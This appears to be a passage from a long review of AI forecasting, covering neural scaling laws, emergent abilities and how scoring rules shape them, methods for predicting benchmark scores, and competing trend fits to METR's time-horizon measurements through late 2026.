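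Kaplan and colleagues estimate the number of weights as about 12 × layers × width². If developers add layers in proportion to width, the number of weights grows as width³, so an exponent of 1 for width becomes 0.33 for the number of weights, almost exactly Chinchilla's value. If they keep the number of layers fixed, the exponent becomes 0.5. The agreement is encouraging, but it was found after Chinchilla's curve had been fitted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the supporting measurements concern the network's output layer and don't show what causes the loss elsewhere. A stronger test would change the network's width or how often the features occur, and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

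*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making a prediction in advance. Its theory covers models limited only by data and uses two properties of text. The first is that the statistical link between two tokens n apart fades as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to Chinchilla's β. The second is that uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit as context grows, and the gap above that limit shrinks as n^(−γ) for n tokens of context.

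1. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured link between two tokens is about P^(−1/2).
2. A model can use context only as far back as the link is stronger than the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives a usable context of n = P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that range, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at that distance, which falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

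For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the theory gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it gives 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the theory within the margins of error over most of the range they tested. No parameter in the formula came from fitting the loss against the amount of data.

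However, γ is less independent of the training runs than β. Almost every long passage is unique, so the uncertainty after one couldn't be measured by counting, and γ was estimated from the losses of the trained networks instead. Different types of network did give similar values.

The tests were also small. The usable context reached a few tens of tokens, while current models have contexts of over 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. In the Wikipedia text, links between tokens weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens apart and at a different rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate. If their theory is right, the exponent could change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts, and small training runs would not show this.

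A power law on its own is also poor evidence for any of these mechanisms, because so many of them produce one. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Barkeshli and others that found power laws in networks trained on random walks, where the data had no power-law structure. Some theory favours a more complicated curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds two power laws together, partly because a simplified mathematical model of training requires that form. None of these theories gives a value for the floor, which made so much difference in the table above.

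### Letting the curve bend

Another approach is to drop the theory and use a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the equation is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ well before the break at x = d, and c₀ + c₁ well after it. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is, and a is the floor. With enough breaks, this equation can fit almost any smooth curve, so Caballero and colleagues fitted it and four other forms to smaller training runs and scored each form's predictions for larger runs. The broken law had the lowest error on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image tasks.

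Most of those language tasks were test questions or translation, and the results look different for ordinary language-model loss. The table gives the typical error of three of the forms when they are extended to larger amounts of training text.

| Size of model (weights) | Pure power law | Power law with a floor | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
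| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

Adding a floor cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22. Also allowing a break cut it by at most another factor of 1.7, and increased it for the smallest model. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the floor, which any theory of language would have required.

The broken law also can't forecast a break that lies beyond the data. In an experiment on adding four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

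Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared six forms of curve on five published collections of language-model runs, holding back roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most computing power. The Chinchilla equation's typical error was between 2.2% and 9.8%, and it beat the broken law on all five. This was a hard test for the broken law because Bryant and Liu followed the usual practice of giving it a single input that combines model size and data, while the Chinchilla equation took the two as separate inputs.

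Their own equation did best, with errors of 0.5% to 6.3%. They designed it by listing what must happen in extreme cases. For example, a model that has learned nothing should do no worse than guessing at random among the tokens in its vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, that is a loss of 10.37. The vocabulary size sets this upper limit, so it needs no fitting. In the Chinchilla equation, by contrast, the predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of training data approaches zero. Their equation also treats new and repeated text separately and allows for loss to rise when a model is too large for its data.

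Such constraints seem to help more than flexibility does. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs and compares four versions that can all approximate the same curves if they have enough breaks. The version with the most built-in structure extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks. Its rules include a floor, and a separate limit for each resource when the others are plentiful. The researchers took most of these rules from patterns in earlier training runs rather than from a theory of learning.

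Sometimes the data show directly which constraint is wrong. In the Chinchilla equation, the benefit of extra text doesn't depend on the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this in hundreds of runs and found that it does, because increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They added one parameter, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

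Setting k = 1 gives the Chinchilla equation. Other values link model size and data much as Kaplan's combined equation did. On one set of three runs well beyond the fitted range, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another set of seven runs, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. With so few runs, these averages are imprecise.

This evidence is a weak basis for ranking the equations, because researchers who propose an equation usually also run the test in which it does best. Bryant and Liu's equation did best in a May 2026 test, but in October *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reported that a newer one did better, on runs with only twice the computing power of those in the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, fitting and evaluation can change a study's conclusions,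 and that many papers don't report enough detail for others to repeat the work.

### Laws for models that also learn to reason

Developers now often train smaller models on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, because smaller models take less computing power to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) counts the computing power needed for both training and use. If users will run 200 billion tokens through a model with 7 billion weights, a model with 5.4 billion weights and a third more training text reaches the same loss with 2.6% less computing power in total. As use grows, the saving grows, and the best combination of model size and training text moves further from the runs used to fit the law.

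The form of the equation matters more there. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted equations only to runs with the recommended balance of text and model size, then predicted runs with other balances. The Chinchilla equation explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's explained 50%, although some of the Kaplan fits had failed to converge. Videau and colleagues found that, at the scale of the largest current training runs, the best ratios of text to weights given by their equation and Chinchilla's differ by a factor of 100.

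Training on text is also only the first stage for current models. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach models to reason at length. They can also use more computing power for each answer. N and D don't measure either of these, and the irreducible loss doesn't limit the gains from them, because it only limits how well a model can predict what people wrote. A model could reach that limit and still get better at mathematics. Even for the first stage, a forecaster needs another fitted curve to predict task scores from loss.

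Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and predicted the later results of a run that used 100,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Their curve levels off because the share of problems a model solves can't exceed 100%, but the fit determines where it levels off and how fast it rises. Caballero and colleagues' 2026 equation also accepts computing power at answer time as an input, and it extrapolated well in the case they tested. Both are curve fits, about as developed as the laws for training loss were in 2020.

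## Can sudden gains in ability be forecast?

Most people care less about a language model's loss than about whether the next model will write working code or find security holes in other people's code. Scores on such tasks often improve less smoothly than the loss. On some tests, models do no better than guessing as they get larger, until one suddenly does. AI researchers call this emergence. It is hard to forecast because scores at chance level are compatible with almost any future curve.

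*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) was the first large catalogue of emergent abilities. They count an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers once it had 13 billion weights, but it needed 175 billion for four or five digits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about ten billion weights scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored far higher.

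Explanations of why a model fails can mislead forecasters. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with about eight times the computing power and neither of the changes they had proposed. A forecaster who trusted their explanation would have wrongly expected more computing power not to help.

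### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

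| Each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first model already gets half its tokens right, but on a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero.

The same reasoning links the score to the loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so for an answer of n tokens

accuracy = pⁿ = e^(−n × loss per token)

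If the loss on these answers follows a power law, then each time developers multiply the model's size by some fixed factor, the loss halves and the accuracy rises to the square root of its previous value. The ten-token score would rise from 0.1% to 3%, then to 18%, 42% and 65%. A plot of these scores against the logarithm of model size is a Gompertz curve, one of the S-shaped curves that microbiologists fit to bacterial growth. The curve follows here from assuming a smooth loss and a strict scoring rule.

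Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they rescored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring rule but used many more questions, even the small models beat chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two of the 39 scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. On multiple-choice tasks, the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

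This explains why warning signs are easy to miss and where a forecaster can look for them. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still at chance, but they objected that this did not reveal the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

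The formula gives the size of a gain only if mistakes are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If each token is right 90% of the time, a ten-token answer would be right about 35% of the time with independent mistakes, but it could be right anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, depending on how the mistakes cluster.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step reasoning in Korean. Scores stayed close to zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, then rose sharply. Straight lines fitted to the 14 weaker models predicted how the five strongest would do on every intermediate step, but not on the last. In one part of the test, the last step was only a simple division, so accumulated errors are a more likely explanation for the jump than a new ability. A forecaster who had drawn a line through the weaker models'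 final scores would still have missed it.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On the two exams, the researchers also tried the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer, and the threshold remained.

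Loss thresholds are only partly useful for forecasting sudden gains in ability. Scaling laws predict when a larger model will reach a loss of 2.2, but nobody knew that the gain would come at 2.2 until a model had passed it. The threshold, like an estimate of the irreducible loss, also doesn't carry over to models trained on different text.

Abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. Du and colleagues compare their thresholds to grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, stays at chance on new ones for a long time, and then learns to solve them perfectly. They suggest that a language model could master one pattern, such as addition, while it is still learning most of its text. This is an analogy, not evidence about their four tests, but it is consistent with a smooth overall loss. If skills are learned separately, as the theory holds, each could arrive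 suddenly while the average loss over thousands of them falls steadily.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that researchers still disagree about how sudden emergence is. Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but rises gradually under a finer one. A forecaster can leave that question open and only needs to know whether anything measurable changes before the jump.

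### From computing power to loss to score

The usual way to forecast a task score has two steps. The first uses a scaling law to predict loss from computing power, often the loss on the correct answers to that task. The second, where most of the difficulty lies, uses a curve, usually S-shaped, to predict the score from that loss.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem for multiple-choice tests, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They followed each question through the stages of scoring:

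1. The model gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this closely tracked computing power for about 90% of the questions.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Now only about 40% of the questions tracked computing power closely.
3. The scorer marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. This weakened the link further.

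The loss on the correct answer doesn't show how much probability the model gives each wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them has 0.5, it is wrong. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. Switching to the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, didn't make scores predictable from the loss either, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

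Another problem is that two models with the same loss may not have the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that such models did have the same abilities if they shared a design and were trained on the same text. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently.

Errors in the first step also carry over into the second and can grow there. In the formula for exact answers, if the total loss on an answer is 3, predicting a loss 5% too low makes the predicted score 16% too high.

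One response is to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted this law directly to scores on twelve benchmarks:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Here C is the computing power, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more computing power than any in the fit. The direct law's average error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Another table in the paper gives the direct law's error as 4.7%, so its lead may be smaller.

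Krajewski and colleagues chose this law because it fits the data, and say they have no mechanism for it. But the same Gompertz curve follows if loss falls as a power law and answers are scored all-or-nothing. That derivation could justify the law for arithmetic problems that require exact answers, but not for multiple-choice tests, where scores also depend on the wrong options.

The direct method also needs a visible trend. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, and found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which varied by task. Their test therefore provides little evidence about abilities that haven't yet appeared.

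### How many tasks follow a regular trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scores. Scores on only 18 (39%) followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

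The 39% figure is a reason not to assume that a task will improve predictably, but it is not an upper limit on the share of tasks that can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden, S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, and a different equation might fit some of those tasks. The classification also depends on the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores changed direction in one set of models and followed a clean trend in another, whose developers had used a different design and a different number of answer options. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend in one set of models only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

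Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with 4 to 34 million weights showed no scaling law, even for loss, when the researchers tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size. A law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Few studies search that widely, and task scores add further noise. Better tuning and metrics would probably raise the 39%, but Lourie and colleagues don't expect better metrics alone to remove the irregular cases.

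### When a trend changes sign

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, found eleven such tasks. The models in the contest had up to 280 billion weights, and a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted further decline. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested PaLM models trained with up to five times more computing power. Scores kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose on one.

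Their explanation is that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task. For example, on a two-option question containing "not", a small model guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model can recall the relevant fact but fails to process the "not", so it picks the wrong option with high confidence. A large model also processes the "not" and answers correctly.

This explanation came after the curves. Someone who had it in advance could have doubted the downward trend, but not predicted when it would reverse. The recovery was also incomplete. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), by the organisers of the prize, reports that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks. Extrapolating an upward trend is also risky, because the organisers found that scores on a test of whether models ignore instructions hidden in their input improved with size at first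 and then got worse.

### Looking for an ability before it appears

Another way to reduce the surprise is to use more models. A single family often has only three to five sizes, and with so few points a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 publicly available models from 21 families. A standard statistical method for finding common patterns showed that one combination of benchmark scores explained nearly 80% of the variation among models, and three explained about 97%. Writing S for these few underlying abilities and C for computing power, the law has two parts:

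- S = θ · log C + ν, where each family has its own θ and ν
- ln(error / (1 − error)) = β · S + α, where β and α are the same for all families

Model families may differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability, but data from all of them can be used to fit the second equation. With that many data points, Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had looked emergent followed a smooth logistic curve, which they could predict from models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta. They also used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

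OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's computing power, so the GPT-4 prediction started from the model's own scores on simpler benchmarks. The result therefore shows only that some of an existing model's test scores can be used to predict others. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained would require θ and ν for its family, and a new training method could change both.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear earlier. Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat until the loss falls to some threshold E, and as a straight line after that:

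score = B + A · max(E − loss, 0)

They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve E = k · (ln D)^a + c to the resulting thresholds, E. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the threshold for a model with no fine-tuning.

For the main test, they fitted the law to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. A margin of 0.1 is wide, since by the published Chinchilla constants it is roughly the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens.

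The warning time is a more useful measure. On MMLU, the law could predict the jump from models with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 times less on school mathematics, and 2.3 and 1.9 times less on two language tests. Snell and colleagues also used these four benchmarks to choose between possible equations, which may make the chosen one look more accurate than it is.

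Snell and colleagues made one prediction they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of a set of difficult programming problems. Using the law, they predicted that models trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already has, and it is hard to say when the method will stop working without knowing which.

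### Where task forecasts stand

Forecasts can extend much further once scores have begun to rise. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of short programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. It used a smooth measure, the average logarithm of the pass rate, but some individual problems still got harder for larger models before they got easier. The two-step method can also work when each task has its own curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits separate curves for 17 tasks and averages them. The averaged curves predicted a score of 0.384 for a model that scored 0.387, although the researchers had left out some tasks and calibrated the curves on models from the same comparison.

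Dropping the assumed equation can help too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many public training runs, and the network predicted scores on 66 tasks 44% better than logistic scaling laws did. It uses the scores and token-by-token losses from the earlier part of a run, so it can forecast only the rest of a run that has already begun. But the learned predictors in an earlier study of BIG-Bench, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), tended to predict scores that were too high and sometimes forecast emergence where none occurred.

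When every model still scores at chance on a task, tests have so far shown that a gain can be forecast only across a two- to fourfold increase in computing power. The increase from GPT-3 to PaLM, which produced the surprise about word meanings, was eightfold.

Developers also keep changing what they do after the main training, which makes forecasting harder. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used data on about 7,000 versions of models to estimate how high a model could score with a given amount of training computation. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer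 models kept scoring above the curve. The test covered only amounts of computation already in the data, so it doesn't show whether the curves hold for larger amounts.

Their data also suggest why mathematics was different. On a test of broad knowledge, models that had completed only their main training already scored close to the curve, so further training had little to add. On mathematics they scored far below it, which left room for better methods to raise the score without an increase in C. A forecaster could measure that gap beforehand and use it to judge which curves are likely to move.

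## Is measured AI ability growing exponentially, faster than that, or levelling off?

A test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, so tracking AI ability over many years requires a measure without a ceiling. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and roughly a working week for the best models by November 2026. Forecasters agree that this growth is fast but disagree about the shape of the curve. Depending on the shape, the horizon at the start of 2030 could be days, about a year, or more than a century.

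### From test results to a trend

Skilled professionals first attempt each task against the clock, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each AI then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a separate logistic curve to each AI's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here t is the task's length, p is the AI's chance of completing it, and α and β are parameters. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are four to one. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that links to METR's report. These figures make β about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length divides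 GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8.

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time, plotted against release date. Its slope gives the doubling time. The first fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so nothing in the method pushes the horizons towards an exponential.

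METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It calls the logistic a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve far below its ceiling wouldn't show signs of slowing either. METR acknowledges that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

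METR has changed its tasks twice since the first estimate, and the doubling time has come down each time.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, mostly taking people 8 hours or less | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 228, with more long tasks | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

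The first row comes from the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also removed some flawed tasks, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The November update comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The 3.6-month figure for that update comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

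The estimates cover different years as well as different tasks. The seven-month doubling time is an average for 2019 to 2025. The four-month figure describes more recent growth, because METR (2026) did not re-estimate models from before 2023 for Time Horizon 1.1. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

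The shrinking doubling time could mean that growth is superexponential, or that the horizon changed pace just once, doubling every seven months until about 2024 and every four months since. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, thought a line with a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, looked better on METR's original graph than an unbroken line. The doubling time would stay near four months after a single break but keep falling under smooth acceleration. The fall to 3.6 months is small enough that the new tasks alone could have caused it.

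### Acceleration on other measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace there.

Programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical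 arguments. These results show that the models' judgement lags behind their coding, but a single round of tests can't show how fast it is improving.

Percentage scores are a poor measure of whether AI ability is accelerating. Suppose an AI's horizon grows exponentially while its β stays equal to GPT-5's, and a forecaster records only its score on one-hour tasks.

| 50% horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
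|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 24% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 76% |
| 16 hours | 91% |
| 64 hours | 97% |

Each row after the first takes about two more doublings of the horizon, so the rows are evenly spaced in time. The score rises faster and then more slowly, although the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. In METR's equation, the log-odds rise linearly whenever log h does, so the score must follow a logistic curve up to 100%. A forecaster who saw only the last three scores might think that progress was levelling off.

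Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, avoids this problem by placing ability on a scale with no upper limit. Epoch uses it to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

### Four shapes, one set of data

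Moss applied item response theory to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data. The model estimates each task's difficulty from its length plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve for each AI's ability as a function of its release date. Ability on this scale corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

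All four fitted about equally well, with cross-validation scores at most about six points apart. Moss then calculated when each would reach a horizon of one month and when it would reach 125 years, the threshold Moss connects with automated coding in the AI Futures Model. The doubling times in the last column follow from those two dates.

| Trend in ability | One month (mean date) | 125 years (mean date) | 95% range for 125 years | Average doubling time between the dates |
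|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 | 2.4 months |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – | – |

The quadratic reaches 125 years in December 2029, when the exponential is still below one year. The last column allows an earlier test, because the doubling time should be well under three months by 2028 if the quadratic is right. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, just below the 3.7 to 5.1 months that Moss estimated for a constant doubling time. This is weak evidence of acceleration because the tasks had changed.

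Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at some date. The estimated date barely moved from the range Moss had assumed before fitting, so METR's data contained almost no information about that date.

A METR author replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would favour an exponential or a slightly superexponential power law. When Moss added the older models, the four scores were at most about three points apart. The older data also had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss warns that all the date ranges are too narrow, because the model treats the times humans take on tasks as exact.

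### A ceiling that models had already passed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that ability might be about to level off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. According to them, METR had also tried a logistic and found a midpoint far in the future.

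Newer data may explain part of this disagreement, and so may the units. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon, while METR fits its trend to the horizon's logarithm. Their table of errors also uses raw horizons, apparently in minutes, since errors that large in hours would exceed every horizon in the data. The typical error is 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 for METR's exponential. The largest values dominate errors in raw units, so the comparison favours a curve that fits the last few models and puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

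A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so doubling the horizons published for models released around June 2025 gives a rough estimate of this curve's ceiling. Figures for o3, released that April, range from 1 hour 32 minutes to about 1 hour 50 minutes, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, is also 1 hour 50 minutes. The implied ceiling is between three and four hours.

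METR had already measured a time horizon above the logistic's ceiling. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR published its estimate for that model in December 2025, before it changed the task suite. A single measurement could be too high by enough to explain this, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours and a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the ceiling. By November the best models were at about ten times the ceiling. That comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but the new tasks would have to inflate horizons tenfold for the ceiling to be right.

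Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with more of a mechanism, in which an AI's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base ability b and reasoning r each follow a logistic curve over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The idea is that larger models and more data drove progress until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning drove it after that. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth stops. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

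Reasoning has reached half its maximum at its midpoint, so its remaining growth can at most double the horizon. Base ability is long past its midpoint and should add little. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have nearly tripled between early June and late November 2026. This is evidence against the model, though so few months are not decisive.

The theory behind Ge and colleagues' model also fits the record less well than it first appears to. They prove that a product of several logistics with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially and then levels off. But the growth rate drops each time a component passes its midpoint, so the doubling time should get longer before the plateau, whereas in METR's data it got shorter. The fitted equation can avoid this slowdown because its reasoning component starts from zero partway through the series, but the proof doesn't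 cover that case. They offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

### How the exponentials did in 2026

We can test the exponentials the same way. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes in late November 2025. Doubling every seven months, the long-run trend, would raise that to about 16 hours a year later, while doubling every four months, the recent trend, would raise it to about 39. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a 40-hour work week. That is very close to the recent trend's forecast and about 2.5 times the long-run trend's. However, the test starts from one noisy measurement and ends with a rounded figure from a different task suite.

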